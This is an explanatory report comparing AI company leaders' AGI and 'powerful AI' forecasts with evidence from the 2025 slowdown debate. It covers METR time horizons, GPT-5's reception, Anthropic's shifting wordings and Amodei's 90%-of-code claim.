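# AI company leaders' AGI timelines in the 2025 slowdown debate

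## What was being predicted, and why 2025 was called a slowdown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across cognitive tasks in general. Companies trying to build it include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. By early 2025 their leaders had begun to give dates for AGI that were only a few years away. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, gathered several of these statements for Fortune. Musk had said that AGI might come as soon as 2025 or 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and dislikes the term AGI, had said that "powerful AI" (roughly, AI better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields) could arrive by 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's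 chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was now confident it knew how to build AGI.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and within days the press was asking whether AI had stopped improving. If it had, most of the company leaders' AGI timelines had no realistic chance of being met. Judging those timelines first requires establishing what each leader was predicting.

### Definitions of AGI

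The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could fill almost any industrial or military role that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, popularised it in the early 2000s with the computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss. The term has since been given several meanings, and the 2025 forecasts use at least three of them.

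OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the work a system does. Matching human workers is not enough, but a system can be useless at many jobs and still qualify, since it only has to outperform humans at "most" of this work.

Legg sets a lower bar for AGI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described it as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more. He has since divided the idea into stages, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies, and artificial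 superintelligence goes beyond that range.

Hassabis, Legg's colleague, uses "AGI" for something close to the upper stage. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes a January interview in which he asked for "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". He added that his benchmark had always included the ability to invent new hypotheses.

Suppose an AI can do every mental task an ordinary office worker can, about as well as that worker, but has never had an original scientific idea. It would be AGI by Legg's lower definition, but not by OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform people, or by Hassabis's, which requires scientific originality. If it became faster and more accurate until it beat people at most paid work, it would meet OpenAI's definition but still not Hassabis's. Company leaders could therefore give dates several years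 apart without disagreeing about the technology. Legg himself puts full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. The paper defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten abilities, adapts psychological tests designed for people, and gives each ability 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models did well on knowledge and very badly on storing long-term memories. The equal weighting is a choice, and it means that a system that retained nothing from one day to the next could still score 90%, even though an employer might have no use for it.

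### Reading a dated forecast

Amodei's "could arrive by 2027" commits him to much less than "I expect it by 2027" would, though the two look much alike in a headline. "Could" rules out almost nothing, so his statement may still have been true even if 2028 comes without powerful AI. Saying "expect" would put the odds above one half, and readers can check a run of such forecasts against events.

Careful forecasters give a spread of probabilities, so how soon they seem to expect AGI depends on which date is quoted. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% over later decades and "never". The most likely single year is 2027, but the median date, by which the total chance reaches 50%, is 2030. Both dates are accurate, but a reporter who quotes 2027 makes the forecaster seem to expect AGI three years sooner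 than one who quotes 2030.

Predicted dates also move later when people repeat a forecast that counts from the present. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in April 2025 that AGI would come "within three to five years", which means between April 2028 and April 2030. Anyone who repeated those words a year later would be predicting AGI between April 2029 and April 2031.

This report uses four labels for predicted dates. A date has *held* if the speaker still gives it for the same achievement and, if the date has passed, the achievement happened. It has *moved* if the speaker now gives a different date, or if the date passed without the achievement. The speaker has *redefined* it if they keep the date but now apply it to a different achievement. It is *not yet due* if it is still in the future as of December 2026. A date that is not yet due can already have moved, since people abandon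 forecasts early, but nobody can yet judge it right or wrong.

### METR's time horizon

The most quoted evidence on whether AI is keeping pace with a forecast that hasn't yet come due is from METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the group's measure. Researchers grade tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then find the length at which an AI starts to fail.

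They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation by writing code for graphics chips takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average did most of the tasks against the clock. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

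*P*(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* and β are fitted separately for each model. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes.

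The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes much sooner. The horizon does not cover everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, compares the human standard to a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. The tasks are also tidier than real work, because a program has to be able to mark them. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a limited resource, and found that each extra point cut the success rate by about eight percentage points. Performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks.

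The measure became famous for its rate of growth. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every 212 days, or seven months, which is a little over threefold a year. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a target of one month of human work, or 167 hours, starting from OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024 and had a horizon of 39 minutes. Eight doublings turn 39 minutes into 166 hours. At 218 days each (a slight variant of the main estimate), they take 4.8 years, which puts the target in the autumn of 2029.

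The forecast date for month-long tasks depends more on the doubling time than on o1's measured horizon. If o1's true horizon was half the measured one, the date slips by one doubling, about seven months. If each doubling takes twice as long, the date slips by 4.8 years. The claim that AI is slowing down is a claim that the doubling time has grown, and one disappointing model is little evidence of that. The paper also reports a faster trend for 2024 and 2025 alone, which would bring month-long tasks as early as 2027 or early 2028, though this trend is based on only six models.

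The trend in METR's chart doesn't give a date for AGI by itself. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to do everything experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential. People who derive AGI dates from the chart therefore have to judge which finite horizon is long enough and how well software tasks represent other kinds of thinking.

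### The launch of GPT-5

People expected a lot from GPT-5, and OpenAI had encouraged them. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each seemed to users like a radical advance over the previous model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and some people had expected its successor as early as that November. On the eve of GPT-5's launch, Altman posted a Star Wars still of the Death Star. He told journalists that using GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic" and called it a "significant step" towards AGI, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (2025). Asked whether AI models still improve as companies add data and computing power, he said they "absolutely" do.

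OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI released it to all ChatGPT users at once, including those on the free plan. The router malfunctioned. Many users also found the new model cold and wanted its predecessor, GPT-4o, back; one complained on Reddit of losing an only friend overnight. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and Altman told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", a remark Roytburg (2025) discussed in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

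A cold manner and a faulty router are product failures, unrelated to whether AI had stopped improving, but they made people more pessimistic about AI progress. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour.

### The case for a plateau

The reports that GPT-5 was not much better than earlier models were more serious. It scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 on several coding tests, and well below xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford reported that testers whose judgement he trusted were lukewarm. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, saw no noticeable improvement in mathematical work. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, immediately concluded, "We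 are seeing the plateau".

The fullest sceptical account came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, two days after the launch. He listed new errors in chess, reading and pictures, and argued that they were the same errors as always. In his view, neural networks do badly on anything too unlike their training data, a point he had been making since 1998. He thought it was confirmed by a new Arizona State University study, which described the step-by-step reasoning of current models as "a brittle mirage" outside familiar territory. He concluded that more data and computing power would not lead to AGI, and that the field should try systems with explicit symbols and models of the world. Marcus allowed that there was "real progress on some dimensions". His thesis concerned the eventual limits of the approach, so a few more good benchmark scores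 could not refute it and a poor launch could do little to establish it.

A different argument, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, reached more readers through The New Yorker, which published his *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* on 12 August 2025. It depends on the difference between pre-training, in which a language model learns from an enormous quantity of text, and post-training, in which its makers refine it for particular kinds of task. In a blog post of the same title, Newport argued that the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from bigger pre-training. When that method brought diminishing returns after GPT-4, he wrote, the companies turned to post-training, which improves scores on selected tests but yields no more great leaps. He compared it to souping up a car one already owns. Marcus supported the argument, saying he did not hear many companies say that the models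 of 2025 were a lot more useful to them than those of 2024.

New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected these headlines to dispute them. In The Conversation's *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?* (2025), an Edinburgh researcher wondered more hopefully whether GPT-5's release might end the race to build ever more complicated models that nobody can understand.

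On 25 August Goldman reported that talk of AGI had gone out of fashion in Silicon Valley. Altman now called AGI "not a super-useful term". Schmidt, four months after his own forecast, urged the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng both called AGI overhyped. Some investors and company executives welcomed the change as a return to useful products. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, suspected that companies were trying to dodge regulation, and said it was smarter for them to talk about AGI "in private with their investors". The change in vocabulary is weak evidence about the technology, since executives may drop a term because progress has disappointed them or because the term has become a nuisance.

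### The case against

The first rebuttal was that GPT-5 had not tested another full step up in pre-training computation. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer the day after the launch, quoted Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model at OpenAI. He said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about a hundred times more pre-training computation than the last, but that GPT-5 had not. Another such step would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

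In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that GPT-5's final training run had probably used less computing power than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. New post-training methods for reasoning had made it possible to get the same performance with less pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would previously have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to match that performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals and short of time, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Its total spending on research computing, including experiments, was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion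 in 2025.

Despite their contrasting titles, Newport and Epoch AI both describe an industry that moved its effort from pre-training to post-training. Newport thinks it moved because pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains, while Epoch AI thinks post-training offered larger gains for the moment. GPT-5 cannot settle this disagreement because OpenAI did not scale up its pre-training. GPT-4.5 is the better test, and it supports the sceptics. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at a "GPT-5", and Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI also warned that post-training could not keep growing at its current pace for much more than a year. It expected larger training runs to return after that, but acknowledged that shortages of good data might hinder them.

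Altman, for his part, said that OpenAI already had better models and lacked the chips to offer them. Outsiders had no means of checking.

Whatever users felt about GPT-5, METR's time-horizon measurements did not show a slowdown. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, a record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 164 days earlier, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. At the long-run trend of one doubling every 212 days, the best model in early August would have reached about 1 hour 41 minutes. GPT-5 beat that by more than half an hour, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was itself above the trend line. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, called the result "somewhat above-trend". GPT-5 also led several prominent tests. According to OpenAI figures in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, it made things up 1.6% of the time in difficult conversations about health, compared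 with 12.9% for o3.

A sceptic's best reply also came from METR. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed they were faster. METR also gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks, and its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review. These results are good evidence that horizons overstate how useful AI was in practice, which fits Marcus's remark about companies. They are much weaker evidence of a plateau, because the trial covered only early-2025 tools and so cannot show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

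METR's measurements over the next few months did not support the idea of a plateau. In November METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 75 minutes to nearly six hours, and judged it on trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released later that month, reached about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher. That was double the figure for GPT-5, which was released less than four months earlier.

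The slope of METR's time-horizon trend is more reliable than any single estimate. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to roughly three and a half hours, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). By May, METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

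## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

Most of the AGI dates cited in 2025 came from remarks by individual executives, but Anthropic put one in its advice to the White House, where it wrote of powerful AI emerging around the end of 2026. Late that year, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he knew of no other AI company with an official forecast, though OpenAI had just announced a research goal with a target date. Between October 2024 and May 2026, Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the company itself worded their expectations in about ten different ways, some of which commit them to far more than others.

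### What counts as powerful AI

The definition comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay about the good that AI might do. It is based on capabilities, so it doesn't require a particular design. Amodei expected powerful AI to resemble today's language models, but allowed that it might be designed differently or consist of several models working together.

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch. It must also be able to use whatever a remote worker can use, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. With these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does so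 with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". Most summaries leave out that phrase, but it makes the definition much more demanding, because powerful AI must then manage better than the world's best manager, who is seldom a Nobel Prize winner.

Powerful AI must also be able to work independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. Greenblatt noted that these durations are ambiguous. Amodei might mean the time a skilled person would need, which is how METR measures time horizons, or the time the AI itself spends working without help. The second standard is much harder to meet, because an AI working at ten times human speed would do ten weeks of human work in one.

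Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing power used to train it can also run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where equipment or software slows it down. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate, perhaps with some specially trained for particular jobs. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

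An AI could be AGI by Legg's lower definition, or by OpenAI's, and still fall well short of this one. But this definition doesn't require the AI to have already changed the world. Amodei thought that slow experiments, missing data, laws and human habits would all limit how quickly it could do so, and his essay concerns the five to ten years after it arrives. His date will therefore have to be judged by examining the systems themselves, since it could be right even if AI has neither cured cancer nor caused mass unemployment by the end of 2027.

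### From "could" to "almost certainly"

Amodei first gave a date in an essay, where he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but that there were ways it could take much longer. He then set timing aside for the rest of the essay. This is a very weak forecast because it gives no latest date and no probability.

Amodei soon became firmer. Before the end of 2024, he was naming 2026 or 2027 by extrapolating curves of model progress, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"*. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said he had been unsure until recently whether AI could surpass people at all, but that this uncertainty was now "greatly reduced". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* quotes him as "relatively confident" that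 models would gradually become better than people at almost everything in the next two or three years, which would be January 2027 to January 2028.

Amodei was less definite in the Davos remarks that Windows Central quotes. He did not know whether the date would be 2027 and thought a later one was plausible, but he did not think it would be "a whole bunch longer than that". In an essay the same month on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027", a line Lockwood quotes in online notes on superintelligence. "Most likely" could mean that 2026 and 2027 together have more than half the probability, or only that no other pair of years has as much.

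The predicted milestone had also changed a little. Being better than almost all humans at almost everything is broader than the October definition, which covers "most relevant fields". But it is less demanding, because the October definition uses Nobel Prize winners as its standard, and they are better than almost all humans in their fields. Amodei seems to treat the two milestones as the same event. The difference would matter if AI reached one a year or two before the other.

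Anthropic first put an outer limit on its forecast in February 2025, in its statement on the Paris AI summit. The company thought the summit had been a missed opportunity and wanted governments to move faster. It wrote that AI would be like a new state full of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The earlier dates repeat the weak claim from October. The 2030 limit is the strongest claim the company has made on the subject, because "almost certainly" can hardly mean less than 90%. If no such AI exists by the start of 2031, Anthropic will have been badly wrong.

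### The two wordings of March 2025

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic sent a formal submission to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic also described the submission in a blog post, but the two documents give different forecasts.

In the blog post, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this view to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei's essay contains no such forecast. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is a weaker claim and includes all of 2027. But in the submission's introduction, Anthropic also predicted without hedging that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration's term ends on 20 January 2029.

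Greenblatt put rough numbers on these wordings. "We expect" sounds like a probability above 50%, while "could" sounds more like a substantial chance, perhaps somewhat over 25%. The sentence about the administration implies something like 80% by January 2029. The first two wordings conflict because they give different probabilities for early 2027, but a 25% chance by then is compatible with 80% by January 2029 if most of the remaining probability falls in the two years between. Greenblatt settled on about 50% by early 2027 to test the forecast.

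The blog post's wording seems to be more than careless editing, because Clark, who often speaks for Anthropic on policy, used much the same words that month. He told *Politico* of a "notion" at the company that powerful AI systems "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the interview on his blog, said he tends to ignore such statements from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but made an exception because he respected Clark's newsletter. So two senior people at Anthropic were prepared to talk as if they expected the early date. The submission is the formal document and is closer to what Amodei had written in October, but the company's lawyers or policy staff may simply have been more cautious on paper.

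Semafor also used the stronger wording, reporting that Amodei "expects" powerful AI systems to "reach consumers as early as next year". This goes further than Anthropic's prediction, which was only that powerful AI would emerge. A company can build a system months before releasing it.

Both March documents also set a lower bar than Amodei's October essay. They describe abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei described an AI that was smarter. They also drop the millions of copies and the 10 to 100 times human speed from their lists of properties, although the submission keeps the phrase about a country of geniuses. An AI that only equalled a Nobel Prize winner, and ran slowly and at great expense, would therefore meet the March definition but not the October one. Greenblatt thought it fairest to hold Anthropic to the October definition, since the company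 cites the essay as its source and would be misleading people if it meant something much easier.

In the same month Amodei made his better-known prediction that AI would soon be writing 90% of code, which came due much earlier.

### After the slowdown debate

Anthropic did not withdraw its forecast after GPT-5's reception in August 2025. According to Redwood Research, Clark confirmed in September that something like the March forecast was still the company's view. Greenblatt knew of nobody else at Anthropic with timelines as short as Clark's and Amodei's, though he believed many of their colleagues had timelines only somewhat longer.

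On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI that Fortune (2026) reported as a call for policymakers and industry to wake up. He repeated his October 2024 definition almost word for word and wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. He saw a "decent chance" of it within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he suspected that it would come "in much less than 5 years". He also asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

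The first of his two arguments addressed the slowdown claim directly. He wrote that every few months the public decides either that AI is hitting a wall or that some breakthrough will change everything, while the abilities of AI systems rise smoothly. Three years earlier, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and now some of the best engineers he knew were handing it nearly all of their coding. If the trend continued, he argued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

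However, a smooth trend does not by itself imply powerful AI in one to two years. Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Reaching tasks that take a 40-hour working week would require 3.3 more doublings, and a 167-hour working month would require 5.4. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach week-long tasks around the end of 2027, just inside Amodei's window, and month-long tasks in early 2029, more than a year outside it. These projections are also for software tasks at which the AI fails half the time, which is far short of outperforming the most capable humans in most fields.

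Much therefore depends on the second argument, that the trend will steepen. Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which was speeding up the development of the next models. He thought it might be only one to two years before one generation of AI could build the next by itself. He was relying on what he could see inside the company, including models due in the following months. Outsiders could not check this evidence, but it is the kind on which an insider might have an advantage.

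In a February interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei put about 90% on a "country of geniuses" within ten years. His hunch was one to two years, or perhaps one to three, which he called more of a fifty-fifty matter. The 90% figure is noticeably more cautious than his Paris statement a year earlier, which gave 2030 as "almost certainly" the latest date. Both could hold only if he thought hardly any of the risk of delay fell between 2030 and 2036. It is more likely that he had become less sure of 2030, or that he never meant "almost certainly" literally.

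### Did the date become 2028?

In May 2026 some news reports attached a new year to Anthropic's forecast. ThePrint, an Indian news site, wrote that the company had warned of transformative systems that could arrive by 2028. The source was an Anthropic policy paper on the contest between the United States and China, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, and the year in the title seems to have misled people. Anthropic wrote in the paper that the country of geniuses "may be close at hand". In the same passage, 2028 is the year by which Anthropic thought the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they tightened export controls. Anthropic did not restate the date it gave in March 2025, and if anything it retreated from giving one.

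A prediction Clark made in the same month also caused confusion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark described a system that people could tell to make a better version of itself, with no further help. This milestone differs from powerful AI because such a system might still be poor at biology or at writing novels. He also put the chance at about 30% by the end of 2027 and thought it unlikely in 2026, according to gentic.news, an aggregator that took these figures from a social-media account's summary of Clark's essay.

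If the 30% chance of an AI that can train its own successor by the end of 2027 is right, it is more relevant to the old forecast than Clark's headline figure. Amodei defines powerful AI as better than the best humans at programming, mathematics and engineering, and running in millions of copies. Greenblatt infers that it could do all or nearly all AI research without people. If so, any company with powerful AI has an AI that can train its own successor, so Clark's chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 could be no higher than about 30%, and his chance for early 2027 must be lower still. Fourteen months earlier, he had told *Politico* that powerful AI "will be built" by then.

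### How far the window moved

The table converts each statement into calendar dates, with "late 2026" meaning October to December and "early 2027" meaning January to April. The second range is Greenblatt's interpretation, though he would charitably allow until June.

| When | Wording | Calendar dates | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | January 2026 at the earliest; no latest date | Weak |
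| January 2025, The Decoder on Davos | "over the next 2 or 3 years" | January 2027 to January 2028 | "Relatively confident" |
| January 2025, DeepSeek essay in Lockwood | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | January 2026 to December 2027 | Above 50%, or only the likeliest period |
| February 2025, Anthropic | "possibly by 2026 or 2027"; "almost certainly no later than 2030" | By December 2027; by December 2030 | Weak; then 90% or more |
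| March 2025, blog post by Anthropic | "we expect" late 2026 or early 2027 | October 2026 to April 2027 | Above 50% |
| March 2025, submission by Anthropic | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027"; "during this Administration" | October 2026 at the earliest; by 20 January 2029 | Perhaps 25% by early 2027; perhaps 80% by January 2029 |
| September 2025, Clark in Redwood Research | Confirms the March view | October 2026 to April 2027 | Not stated |
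| January 2026, Amodei | "as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 to January 2028 | "Decent chance" |
| February 2026, Amodei to Patel | One to two years, perhaps one to three; ten years | February 2027 to February 2029; by February 2036 | About 50%; about 90% |
| May 2026, Clark in Axios and gentic.news | AI fully trains its successor (a different milestone) | By December 2027; by December 2028 | About 30%; above 60% |

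Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI moved later by about a year. In October 2024, 2026 was 15 to 26 months away, so "one to two years" would have been a fair paraphrase of what he wrote then. In January 2026 he used that paraphrase, introducing it with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*". He does not appear to have noticed, or at least did not mention, that repeating the interval changed the date.

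How far Anthropic's expected date has moved depends on which of its March 2025 wordings is used. In the blog post, powerful AI was more likely than not by the spring of 2027. Eleven months later, Amodei gave roughly even odds for a window that closes in February 2028 or February 2029, one to two years later than the blog post's date. In the submission, however, early 2027 was only a possibility, and measured against that wording, his 2026 statements would reflect little change in his view. The blog post is the better guide to what Anthropic wanted people to believe, given Clark's remarks at the time and his confirmation in September, so the expected date has moved from early 2027 to somewhere around 2028.

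Anthropic has not redefined powerful AI, since Amodei was still using his original definition in January 2026. The forecast has not formally failed either, because as of December 2026 the "late 2026" part of its window has a few weeks left and the "early 2027" part has not yet arrived. The limits of January 2029 and the end of 2030 are further off. Whether the AI systems of late 2026 already come close to meeting the definition is a separate question from what Anthropic predicted.

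### The call to slow down

By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was chiefly worried that AI was improving too fast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another of his essays from that year, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September he published *We must pace the frontier*, in which he wrote that progress had sped up sharply and called for a deliberate slowdown. The commentators of August 2025, by contrast, had thought that AI was slowing down by itself.

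This makes his forecasts harder to judge later. If companies or governments did as he asked, powerful AI might arrive late even without a technical obstacle. That could hardly explain a missed forecast in early 2027, only months after the essay, but it could explain one in 2029 or 2030.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. It published the figures in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. In May, its new Anthropic Institute had promised to release more detail on how AI tools had sped up the company's work. Axios called the institute partly a "positioning play" for a company whose brand rests on being responsible, but considered the admission no less real. Anthropic returned to the subject in June in *When AI builds itself*.

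Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, an obvious weakness because a model may be a poor or biased judge of how much of a project another version of itself led. Such an error would probably affect the February and August ratings alike, so the rise is more believable than the exact level. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months fits Amodei's claim that the feedback loop was speeding up, and it would be very hard to reconcile with a plateau.

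The share of work that Claude leads is less useful for predicting when powerful AI will arrive. It does not measure how much Claude speeds up the work, because the projects that people still lead may be the bottlenecks. Its growth rate also cannot continue for long, because a share of 26% can double only once before another doubling would exceed 100%. To reach Clark's milestone, Claude would have to lead all of the work needed to build its successor, without supervision.

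## Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, four days after Anthropic sent its forecast of powerful AI to the White House, Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The think tank's president, Mike Froman, asked him how AI would affect jobs, and Amodei took programming as his example. He said a world in which AI writes 90% of the code was not far off, adding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

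The deadline for 90% therefore fell between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the deadline for essentially all code in March 2026. He made a real forecast about 90% when he said "I think we'll be there", but "may" committed him to very little about essentially all code. He gave no probability for either, although minutes earlier he had given a 70 or 80% chance of AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners within two to four years. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) soon dropped the "may" and had him predicting that AI would be writing all code in a year's time.

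Amodei expected that programmers would still be needed then to decide what a program should do, make the main design choices, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the result was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive while it was still bad at these tasks, but would eventually take them over too.

### Whose code, and which code

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Froman had asked about jobs in general, which suggests that Amodei meant the whole software industry, and Fortune took the prediction to cover all code. Amodei later defended it by pointing to Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. The prediction is much easier to fulfil there, since Anthropic's engineers get its models first and have strong reasons to use them.

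He also did not say what counts as code. Programmers write a lot of code they never keep, such as a script they run once to tidy a file. Code they keep is "merged", or added to the shared code base that products run on. Suppose an engineer merges 100 lines in a day, half of them written by AI, and the AI also writes 400 lines of scripts the engineer throws away. AI has written 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code. Counting commits (saved sets of changes) would give a third answer, because a one-line fix and a thousand-line feature can each be one commit.

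### At the six-month deadline

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He said people thought his prediction had failed because the company had not fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* omitted that qualification.

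Greenblatt examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood Research published the same month. Drawing on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, he concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but only around 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted any code that was at all useful, including scripts that ran once. He didn't think most listeners would have understood Amodei to mean that, so he judged the prediction probably false.

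Outsiders cannot check Greenblatt's private conversations, but Anthropic later confirmed the distinction he drew. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, explains in a footnote that the company's leaders included scripts and experimental code in their public estimates of 90% or more.

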